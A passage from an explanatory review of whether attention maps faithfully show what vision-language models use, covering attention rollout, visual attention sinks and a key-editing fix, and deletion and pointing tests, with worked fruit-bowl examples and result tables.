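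On VQA 2.0, a standard collection of questions about photographs, raw attention failed this test in 40% of cases. The next table gives averages for the two transformers tested, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which both answer questions about images.

| Measure | Random weights | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations | 0.468 | 0.454 |
| Loss of confidence after removing the top-ranked inputs | 0.028 | 0.136 |
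| Rank correlation with the size of each input's effect | 0.000 | 0.360 |

Attention was clearly better than chance at finding inputs with a large effect, but hardly better than chance at finding inputs that supported the answer. Multiplying the weights by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggest, lowered the share of violations only to 0.423, presumably because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Gradients have a sign, and the methods that combined them with attention did much better, with shares between 0.212 and 0.287. But a sign alone is not enough, since multiplying the gradient by the input gave 0.501, which is worse than random weights.

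The 40% probably overstates how often the brightest region is evidence against the answer. The test counts any rise in confidence as a violation, even a rise of 0.001. Removing a region can also raise confidence when the region supports the answer. In the first table, the bananas contributed 0.07 to "yellow", but deleting them raised its score because their weight shifted to the bowl, which contributes more to "yellow" per unit of weight.

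A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the contributions of different heads can also cancel. If two heads each give the bananas a weight of 0.6, and their value is 2 in one head and −2 in the other, the net contribution is zero, but a map that averages the heads' weights still shows 0.6.

### Mixing across layers

So far, we have assumed that the vector at the bananas' position represents the bananas. In a transformer, this becomes less true with every layer, because attention mixes in information from other positions, as the recurrent models mixed information from different words.

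Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each vector in BERT depends on each input word. After the first of the 12 layers, the word at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this dependence. Its share fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. The original word still stood out, since their texts averaged 58 tokens and an even split would give each about 1.7%. It was the largest contributor at 70% of the positions in the last layer. They could also recover the original word from its final vector 93% of the time with a simple linear transformation. Evidently, a vector can still identify its original word while depending mostly on other words.

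Most of the added context came from neighbouring words. If image patches mix in the same way, the mixing would blur a heatmap more than scramble it, but an experiment on a text model can't show whether they do.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input with a method called attention rollout. For each layer, they average the attention matrix *W* over the heads and mix it equally with the identity matrix *I*:

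$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to the new one. They then multiply the matrices of all *L* layers:

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Suppose that, in an earlier layer, the bananas' position gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the bowl, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. With the residual connection, the bananas' vector is then 60% bananas and 40% bowl. If the answer position later reads the three regions with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, rollout assigns 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 to the bananas and 0.24 + 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.51 to the bowl. The bowl is now the brightest region. (This leaves out the half that the answer position keeps for itself, which does not affect the comparison.)

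Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and computed the rank correlation between these effects and attention.

| Attention measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

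This looks like a clear success for rollout in the later layers, but the result did not hold for DistilBERT, a model that classified film reviews. There, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout corrects for only one of these problems. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that it omits the value vectors, the output matrices, normalisation, and the feed-forward parts of each layer. It would therefore still rank the bananas first in the table at the start of this section. They also note that multiplying the attention matrices of many layers can make all the rows of the result nearly the same, so that every position appears to draw on the input in the same proportions. In their transformers, which predicted people's age from blood measurements, the rows did become more alike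 with depth. If that happens in a VLM, rollout will produce nearly the same map for every word of the answer.

Rollout also estimates a patch's contribution regardless of which class has the highest score, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so it would produce the same map for "yellow" and "green". It has a further problem with models that generate text, because each token can read only from earlier ones. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to such a model, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches.

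### Other routes and spare evidence

Users usually see a map of the attention from the question or the answer to the image. But the model can also pass visual information through the text tokens. At an early layer, information about the fruit's colour may be added to the word "bananas" in the question, and the answer position can later get it from that word. Any attention from the answer position to the fruit may then add nothing new.

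*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that the route through the text tokens can be sufficient. The experiment gave a model an image of random noise, but replaced the vectors at the text tokens, in all layers, with those from a run on the real image. The model could still recover the correct answer. In normal use, however, the model relied on direct attention to the image and used the text tokens only as a secondary source. So this direct attention usually contributes to the answer, but blocking it may change little because the text tokens can serve as a backup.

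The layer after which a model no longer needs the image depends on the task. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) describes experiments that removed all the image tokens after a chosen layer. Caption quality dropped sharply when the tokens were removed early, and came close to normal only when they were kept until the later layers.

A region can also seem to have little effect because another region in the photograph provides the same information. Suppose there are two bunches of bananas, each with a weight of 0.45 and a value of 2, and a table with a weight of 0.10 and a value of 0. The score for "yellow" is 1.8. It is still 1.64 without one bunch, but falls to 0 without both. Deleting one region at a time would therefore suggest that neither bunch matters much. The map is correct in this case, whereas it is misleading when a heavily weighted region has a short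 or irrelevant vector. Single deletions look the same in both cases, so it is useful to delete regions in groups as well.

Redundancy has limits as an explanation. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares removing every token that overlaps an object with removing the same number of tokens chosen at random or by a gradient method. In all three models, removing the object's tokens did far more damage to both naming and locating the object. The background was evidently a poor substitute for them. The gradient method may have done less damage because it left parts of the object in place, which are often enough to recognise it.

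Highly attended tokens can also matter a great deal as a group. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports an experiment that blocked text tokens from attending to selected visual tokens. Performance dropped considerably when the blocked tokens had the strongest attention links to the text, and hardly at all when they had the weakest. This is compatible with everything above, because a group of highly attended regions can contain the evidence even if the region with the highest weight contributes nothing.

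### What the mathematics of one layer can settle

For a sufficiently simple model, the relation between attention and other explanations is a matter of proof. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear final layer. With a single head, their formula for the gradient of the output with respect to a token's input vector is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \Big( W_\ell v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s W_\ell v_s \Big) W_k^\top q \right]$$

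where $W_\ell$ is the final layer, $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and *q* is the query of the token used for classification. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the token contributes while its weight stays the same. The second is the effect of changing the weight. It contains the difference between the token's value and the weighted average, which is the same quantity that decided whether a deletion raised or lowered the score. For the bananas, it is 0.1 − 0.71 = −0.61.

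The attention weight multiplies everything else in this formula, so in this model a token with a weight near zero must have a gradient near zero, unless the other quantities are huge. A high weight doesn't guarantee a large gradient in favor of the answer, because the part in brackets can be small or point against the answer. Users could therefore use an attention map from this model to find words they can ignore, but not to identify the words that mattered.

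They also analysed LIME, a popular method that treats the model as a black box. LIME hides random sets of words behind a placeholder, records the predictions, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the words' importance. For one head and distinct words, the coefficient of word *j* is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\,(\alpha_j v_j - \alpha_h v_h)$$

where *h* marks the placeholder at the same position. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the fruit bowl's coefficients would be about 0.10, 1.10 and −0.14, which puts the bowl first and gives the table the correct sign. (Three regions are far too few for the theorem to apply, so this is only an illustration.) If the final layer maps a word's value vector to zero, the word's own part of the coefficient vanishes, whatever its weight. Lopardo and colleagues consider this an advantage of LIME over attention.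 But the formula also shows a weakness, since a placeholder with a large contribution of its own would distort the result.

The gradient formula is exact for this architecture, but the LIME result depends on several assumptions. The text must be long but much shorter than the model's maximum input length. All its words must be different, although in experiments the formula also matched LIME well on reviews with repeated words. The value vectors must be bounded, and the exponentials of the attention scores must be bounded both above and below. This last condition implies that every weight becomes tiny as the input window grows, so the theorem does not cover a region that holds 67% of the attention in a large input.

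The proofs show that gradients and LIME both take account of the final layer, which attention ignores, but they don't show that either method is faithful. The model also has no second layer in which positions could mix, and no non-linear steps after the attention. In a model with more layers, a region with a low weight may still affect the answer, because its information can get there through another position. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers. For one film review, the average attention in its first layer had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of LIME's coefficients.

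## Why do some image regions draw attention whatever the question?

Some image regions, called visual attention sinks, draw a large share of attention whatever the question. They resemble the separator tokens in BERT, which had large attention weights but short value vectors. Researchers first explained such tokens in language models.

### From first words to blank patches

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that most layers of the language model Llama-2 give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. The paper attributes this to the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. A head whose query matches nothing in the text must therefore still put its weight somewhere, and every later position can attend to the first tokens.

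They tested whether the meaning of those tokens mattered by having the model read a book with access to only 1,024 tokens at a time. When these were the most recent 1,024, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they were the first four tokens of the book and the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks raised it only to 5.60. The model's predictions evidently depend on having tokens in those positions, but very little on what those tokens mean.

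Vision transformers, which most VLMs use as their vision encoders, have a similar peculiarity. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of patches in the image model DINOv2 had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches looked much like their neighbours, as patches of plain background do. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from its vector 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches, but only 22.8% of the time for these. However, one of these vectors was enough to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch's vector.

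Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, to store this information, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and adds registers without retraining.

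*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) named these regions visual attention sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same irrelevant patches received high attention for both "knife" and "cup". Their vectors had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the token that marks the beginning of the text. Blocking attention from the text to these patches barely affected performance, while blocking it to the same number of random patches lowered performance significantly. A patch's location only weakly indicates whether it is a sink. In one collection of photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all visual tokens.

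Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, object that this may conflate sinks that arise in the language model with sinks that come from the vision encoder and carry the kind of global information that Darcet and colleagues described. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both kinds received more than seven times as much attention per token as ordinary visual tokens. The model did well on questions about the overall scene when the encoder's sinks were its only visual input, but it did better on questions about local details without them. So a bright patch of wall in a heatmap can hold information about the whole photograph. The heatmap is still misleading, because the user sees only wall there.

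### What makes an image token a sink

None of this explains why a particular token becomes a sink. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for the cause in ten models from four families. They used V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs and provides a box around each target object. For each image token *j*, they averaged the attention from the question's tokens over all heads and divided it by the total for the image. This gives the token's share $r_j$ of the attention on the image. With *n* image tokens, a token is a sink if it lies outside the target box and

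$$n\,r_j \ge 100$$

A sink receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over all image tokens. A V\* photograph takes up about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so each sink receives at least 3% of the attention on the image. For each model, the table shows the layer where sinks receive the largest share, excluding the first quarter of layers.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Share of image attention |
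|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% |

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models. Sinks hold 2% of the attention in the first and 24% in the second, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the language model largely decides whether a VLM has sinks. Model size also matters, since the smallest Qwen3-VL has much weaker sinks than the two larger ones. The question has little effect on which sinks appear. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a generic prompt, the sets of sinks in the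 late layers before and after the change had an overlap of 0.73 to 0.92, where 1 means identical sets.

Earlier researchers had identified sinks by the length of their vectors or by extreme values, but these signs failed in some model families. Zhang and colleagues looked at the direction of the keys instead. Every VLM has a text sink, usually one of the first tokens, which in Qwen3-VL-8B takes 74% of the question's attention. They measured how closely each image token's key $k_j$ aligns with the text sink's key $k_t$, after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$ from both:

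$$c_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar{k},\; k_t - \bar{k} \rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the token's key differs from the average image key in the same direction as the text sink's key does. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so a query that gives the text sink a high score will tend to give such an image token a high score too, whatever the question. This measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models where sinks held more than 15% of the image attention.

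The alignment also causes the attention. On 20 photographs, Zhang and colleagues removed the text sink's direction from the keys of the aligned tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, and those tokens' share of the image attention fell from 68% to zero. Removing a random direction left it at 66%. They also gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens in four models, and those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

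In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found the same in four VLMs by copying vectors from the text sink to another token in the prompt. Copying the key drew attention to that token, while copying the value did not.

### Removing the sinks with a key edit

Since one direction is responsible, Zhang and colleagues could remove the sinks without deleting anything from the image. For every image token with $c_j$ above 0.5, they replace the key's component along the text sink's direction $\hat{u}$ with the median for the image:

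$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \Big( \langle k_j, \hat{u} \rangle - \operatorname*{median}_{j'} \langle k_{j'}, \hat{u} \rangle \Big)\, \hat{u}$$

If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer qualify, the method leaves that layer unchanged, because the alignment is then a property of the whole image. It does not change the queries or values in any layer.

In the fruit bowl example, suppose the scores are again 2 for the bananas and 1 for the bowl, but one patch at the corner of the table has become a sink with a score of 4. The first text token has a score of 5. The rest of the table still scores 0 and is left out to keep the example small.

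| Position | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text token | 5 | 69.6% | 5 | 93.0% |
| Corner of the table | 4 | 25.6% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Bananas | 2 | 3.5% | 2 | 4.6% |
| Bowl | 1 | 1.3% | 1 | 1.7% |

Nearly all the weight taken from the corner goes to the text token, because the softmax divides it in proportion to the other tokens' existing weights. The bananas gain only about one percentage point. But a heatmap shows only the image, and the bananas' share of the image's weight rises from 11% to 67%.

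The edit had the same effect in the four models that have strong sinks and use full attention in every layer. The first two columns of results are averages over several layers.

| Model | Most-attended image token in target box | Text sink's share of question attention | Same answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 98% |
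| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 97% |

Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The change was small because the sinks' value vectors were very short and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by length.

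This is strong evidence that these models don't need their sinks. It doesn't show that the edited map is once again "a record of where the model looks", as Zhang and colleagues claim. The target box marks where a person would have to look, so the 47% figure measures how plausible the map is. The target became the brightest region only because the competing regions had been removed, and nobody has yet shown that the model's answer depended on it.

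More attention on the target doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. Kang and colleagues moved attention from the sinks to other image tokens in selected heads and reported small gains in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B, attention on the target rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed the same.

The text sink also influences the edited map. Zhu and colleagues found that the keys of ordinary image and question tokens also have components along the sink's direction. Strengthening a positive component raised a token's attention on average, and strengthening a negative one lowered it. The key edit doesn't change these smaller components, so they can still affect which ordinary region looks brightest.

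Reading the map from a different layer also avoids most sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they appear about halfway through the network. At the best layer, the most-attended token was in the target box on 80% of the images without any edit. *SAGE* (2026) also reports that attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt, while attention in early and late layers concentrates on nearly the same regions for every prompt.

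### Gemma-4 reads its sinks

In Gemma-4, Google's open model family, the sinks do affect the output. Most of its layers use a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. When a large image separates the start of the text from the question, the text sink falls outside the window, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by shrinking the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. In the sliding-window layers, the text before the image then took 37% to 49% of the question's attention, and attention on the strongest image token fell by about two thirds or more. (The smaller image was also less detailed, so the window may not account for all of the change.)

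These sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and their contribution was at least as long as the layer's whole attention output. Editing their keys hardly cleared the attention map, but Gemma-4-12B gave the same answer only 85% of the time, and Gemma-4-E2B only 78%. A developer therefore can't assume that a bright background patch is harmless. But its effect on the output doesn't prove that the model uses the patch's content, since the token may only be a substitute for the text sink.

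### Cropping by the cleaned map

Zhang and colleagues ran a practical test in which they used the map to choose which part of a photograph to show a model again. When the model becomes uncertain about its next token while reasoning, their program crops the most-attended window, a third of the image's width and height, and inserts it as a second image. It reads the map from two middle layers and applies the key edit only for this purpose. For Gemma-4, it skips the edit and uses full-attention layers.

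Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain across all 40 was 4.3 points. In the 28 combinations also tested with the raw map, the average gain was 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one.

The difference in where the crops landed was much larger. On V\*, the cleaned map's crop contained the centre of a target in 90% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B and 89% for Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 22% and 8% for the raw map's crop. The crop covers about a ninth of the photograph, so 8% is no better than random placement. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 2.6 points with the cleaned map's crop and fell by 2.1 with the raw map's.

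For the 8B model, the gains on V\* were 3.7 and 2.1 points, a difference of only three questions out of 191. The evidence is better on HR-Bench 4K, another benchmark of large photographs, where the gains were 4.1 and 0.8 points. The experiments did not include a comparison with a random crop, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model any part of the image again at higher resolution.

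### Attention at the border

Attention also favours the edges of the image. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, measured this in four VLMs with 1,800 image-question pairs, as part of a project to train a model's attention. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, then divided each region's share of the attention by its share of the image patches. A ratio of 1 means the region receives attention in proportion to its size. For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for boxes people had drawn around the regions needed to answer the questions.

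| Source | Outermost ring of patches | Rest of the image | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left corner |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left corner |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right corner |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right corner |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

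InternVL3.5-8B divides these images into 16 × 16 patches, so the outermost ring contains 60 of 256 patches, or 23%. A ratio of 1.18 means the ring gets about 28% of the attention. The excess is modest, but the regions people identify as relevant fall there only about half as often as they would if spread evenly. The corners are a more serious problem for anyone who picks the patch with the most attention.

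Sinks probably explain only part of this pattern. After the key edit, Zhang and colleagues still found the most-attended token on the outermost row or column several times more often than chance in the late layers of every model. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL that they used for cropping, the rate was no higher than chance.

### Editing the brightest box

Suppose a developer wants to show the man's relative what the answer depends on. The program divides the photograph into boxes, adds up the attention in each, and edits the box with the highest total. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where sinks are strongest, about four tokens hold two thirds of the attention. If the map comes from that layer, a box containing two of those tokens has about as much attention as all the ordinary regions together.

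The program will therefore probably edit something like the corner of the table. The answer will remain "yellow", and the relative may conclude that the model doesn't depend on the fruit, although the program never changed the fruit. If the man then asks what the bowl is made of, the program will probably edit the same corner, because the sinks hardly change with the question. Painting the box grey may even make things worse, since Darcet and colleagues found their unusual patches in uniform areas like a grey box.

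An obvious remedy is to ignore the tokens with the most attention and use the rest of the map. Zhang and colleagues also tried this, choosing which tokens to remove without using the target boxes. The table shows how often the most-attended remaining token was in the target box, averaged over the upper half of the layers.

| Model | Raw map | Tokens above 100× removed | Tokens above 10× removed | Key edit |
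|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 18% | 28% | 66% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 50% | 5% | 61% |

A threshold of 100 times the uniform share misses weaker sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the key edit caught about three more tokens per image, each with 10 to 100 times the uniform share and a key aligned just as closely with the text sink's. Lowering the threshold to 10 removes those tokens, but it also removes much of the target, whose tokens often fall in the same range. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85% of the tokens above 100 times the uniform share were inside the target box, so masking them mostly removes the region the developer was looking for. Brightness alone can't distinguish a sink from the target, and although the keys can in these models, a finished heatmap doesn't include them.

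## Does deleting the regions a vision-language model attends to change its answer?

It depends on the question and the attention map. In one set of tests from 2026, deleting the most attended regions changed more answers than deleting random regions when the questions were about text in photographs, but not when they were about objects and their relations. Other researchers report that regions chosen by attention work nearly as well as regions marked by people. These experiments used a model's ordinary attention, not the specially trained attention that produced the large drop on V\* Bench. They also differed in which attention weights went into the map, how much of the image was removed, and what replaced it.

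### A map built from yes-or-no questions

The most detailed negative results come from *AnswerMap*, which also proposes a rival to attention maps. The rival method needs only the model's output probabilities. It cuts the photograph into eight horizontal bands and eight vertical ones, shows each band to the model alone, and asks whether the thing in the user's query is present. It then takes the probability of "yes" against "no" for each band. The value of a cell in the map is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

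$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose there are only three rows and three columns, and the bananas are in the left column of the middle row. The model might give "yes" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for the rows, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for the columns.

| | Left (0.8) | Centre (0.3) | Right (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (0.1) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Middle (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
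| Bottom (0.2) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A full map has 64 cells but takes only 16 questions. Using so few questions can make the map highlight the wrong cells. If one bunch of bananas is at the top left and another at the bottom right, both rows and both columns get a high probability, so the map also highlights the other two corners, which contain no bananas. Very thin bands also fail because the model can no longer recognise what is in them.

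The paper tests this band map and several others in two ways. In the pointing test, the model gives the coordinates of an object described in words, and the researchers check whether the map is bright there. The score, AUC, is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test, described earlier, paints eight of the 64 cells grey. It uses questions the model had answered correctly from TextVQA, which covers writing in photographs, and GQA, which covers objects and how they relate.

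The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. Occlusion covers one cell at a time and records how the output changes. The gradient-based method combines attention with gradients.

| Map | Pointing (AUC) | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band map | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
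| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, deleting the most attended cells changed roughly 70 of 400 answers, while deleting random cells changed roughly 30, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the band map shows that many more answers could have been changed. On GQA, deleting the most attended cells changed no more answers than deleting random ones.

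A random region sometimes covers the evidence, so the paper also tested random regions that avoided any cell that one of the methods had chosen. Deleting these regions changed 3.3% of answers on TextVQA and 2.7% on GQA. Against this stricter control, attention looks better on TextVQA, but deleting the regions it picks still makes almost no difference on GQA.

### How far the negative result goes

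The paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests is too strong. Attention passed the deletion test on TextVQA, though weakly. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored 0.634 in the pointing test, clearly above chance and ahead of every other method except the band map. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the 8B model has a layer where the most-attended token is usually on the target. The deletion results for attention cover only the 4B model, so we don't know whether deleting the regions highlighted by the 8B model's better map would also have changed more answers.

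The researchers chose the "best" attention layer using the pointing task, so a different layer might have done better on TextVQA or GQA. Even on the pointing task, the last layer had a higher AUC than the "best" one, so they must have ranked the layers by some other measure.

The pointing test is weak evidence of faithfulness. It compares the map with the location the model outputs for an object, and the band map comes from giving the same model nearly the same prompt. A model can locate the bananas in an image even if its answer, "yellow", came from general knowledge.

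In the deletion test, which is fairer, the new method's band map changed only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points more answers than occlusion did on the other three models. Its main advantage is that it needs 16 questions instead of 65. Occlusion, an old and simple method that tests the model's output directly, also found far more of the regions that mattered than attention did, so attention's low scores do not depend on accepting the new method.

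### Results in attention's favour

Hutchinson and colleagues reach a different conclusion about charts, reporting that a deletion metric validates the causal faithfulness of their attention maps. Charts are a favourable case because the height of a particular bar usually appears nowhere else in the image. The random control is especially important for charts, because covering the numbers on an axis can make every bar's value unreadable, whichever bar the question is about.

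A less direct test comes from Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, whose aim was to detect wrong answers. They add up the attention from the generated tokens to each image patch, over all heads and a range of middle to late layers. They then block the model from attending to the highest-scoring patches and measure how much its uncertainty rises. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The final score is

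$$s = H(y \mid v, t) - \alpha \big( H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t) - H(y \mid v, t) \big)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the answer *y* given the image *v* and the text *t*, and α sets how much the masked image counts. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Suppose α is 0.3 and the model answers "yellow" with an entropy of 0.2. If masking the attended patches raises the entropy to 1.4, the score is 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.2 = −0.16. If the entropy rises only to 0.3, the score is 0.17. The answer is more suspicious in the second case because the model was nearly as sure of it without those patches.

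Park and colleagues tested the choice of patches on VisualCoT, a collection of questions with boxes around the visual evidence. They compared the attention mask with a mask over the annotated evidence, a random mask and a blank image. The results are AUROC values, the percentage of cases in which a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. Guessing would give 50.

| What the mask covers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
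|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated evidence | 78.6 | 69.2 | 77.7 |
| Most attended patches | 77.8 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| Whole image | 75.2 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| Random patches | 73.3 | 65.1 | 74.0 |

Attention comes within about a point of the annotations in all three models and beats random patches by about three to four and a half points, so it picks out some relevant regions.

However, two features of the setup make the similarity between the first two rows less impressive. First, α was only 0.3 for LLaVA and 0.1 for the other two models on this dataset. With α at 0.1, the entropy on the intact image has 11 times the weight of the entropy on the masked one, so even a very bad mask couldn't change the score much. Second, the attention masks were large, covering 60% of the patches in LLaVA and 50% in the others. Even a map that is only roughly right will often have the evidence in its brightest half.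 Park and colleagues found that small masks tended to work worse, and suggest that this is because they are too specific or too noisy.

The experiment with misleading photographs is closer to the yellow bananas. It used ViLP, which pairs the same question with one image that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. With LLaVA, entropy alone had an AUROC of 83.2 on the images that fit and 48.4 on those that didn't, slightly worse than guessing. The rise in entropy after masking scored 60.9 on the images that fit and 75.2 on the others. So masking the attended regions gave useful information where the model's confidence was misleading. But the comparison with random masks was done on VisualCoT, so a random mask might have helped on ViLP too.

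Mann and colleagues also found that hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points.

### Questions that hardly need the image

An attention map can pass a deletion test only if the model's answer depends on some part of the image. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing without Looking* that it often does not. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph, removing 75% of the image tokens at random lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4B Qwen3 model by only about three percentage points.

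Without any image, nearly every model's accuracy on these yes-or-no questions dropped to about 50%, which is chance. But a rough impression of the scene was often enough to answer correctly. For example, a baseball game probably involves a baseball glove, even if no glove is visible in the photograph.

In a more specific test, Lan and colleagues located the object in question and removed it. They blacked out its exact shape, blacked out a whole box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with an unrelated object. The table shows how often the models still said the object was there.

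| Model | Intact image | Object black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Even if an attention map marked the object perfectly, painting the object's outline black would change only about 5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, compared with about 18% of the 4B model's. The map would score low on the 8B model because hiding the object rarely changes its answers. A low deletion score therefore means little until we know how many answers the best possible deletion would change.

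For Qwen3-VL-4B, *AnswerMap* also deleted the entire image, to separate the questions that needed it from those the model could answer without it. Among the answers that needed the image, deleting the band map's region changed 57.4% on TextVQA and 30.0% on GQA, where yes-or-no questions were left out. Combining these figures with the band map's overall rates gives a rough estimate that 89% of the TextVQA answers needed the image, but only two thirds of the GQA answers did. This is one reason why every method did worse on GQA. It doesn't explain attention's poor result there, because the band map and occlusion were tested on the same questions and still changed several times as many answers as random regions did.

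Other negative results are harder to interpret. *AIM-CoT* (2025) reports that masking the 50 most attended regions lowered scores on M3CoT and ScienceQA by less than 1%, averaged over four VLMs. Attention may have marked the wrong regions, or even the right regions may have mattered little, because both benchmarks involve reasoning about subjects that are covered extensively in language models' training text.

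Even when a question needs visual evidence, a model can answer it correctly without using that evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which a model could answer before it had received the relevant evidence. Its accuracy was 42% when every correct answer counted, and 27% when correct answers counted only if the model had already received the evidence.

### Which map, and how much to delete

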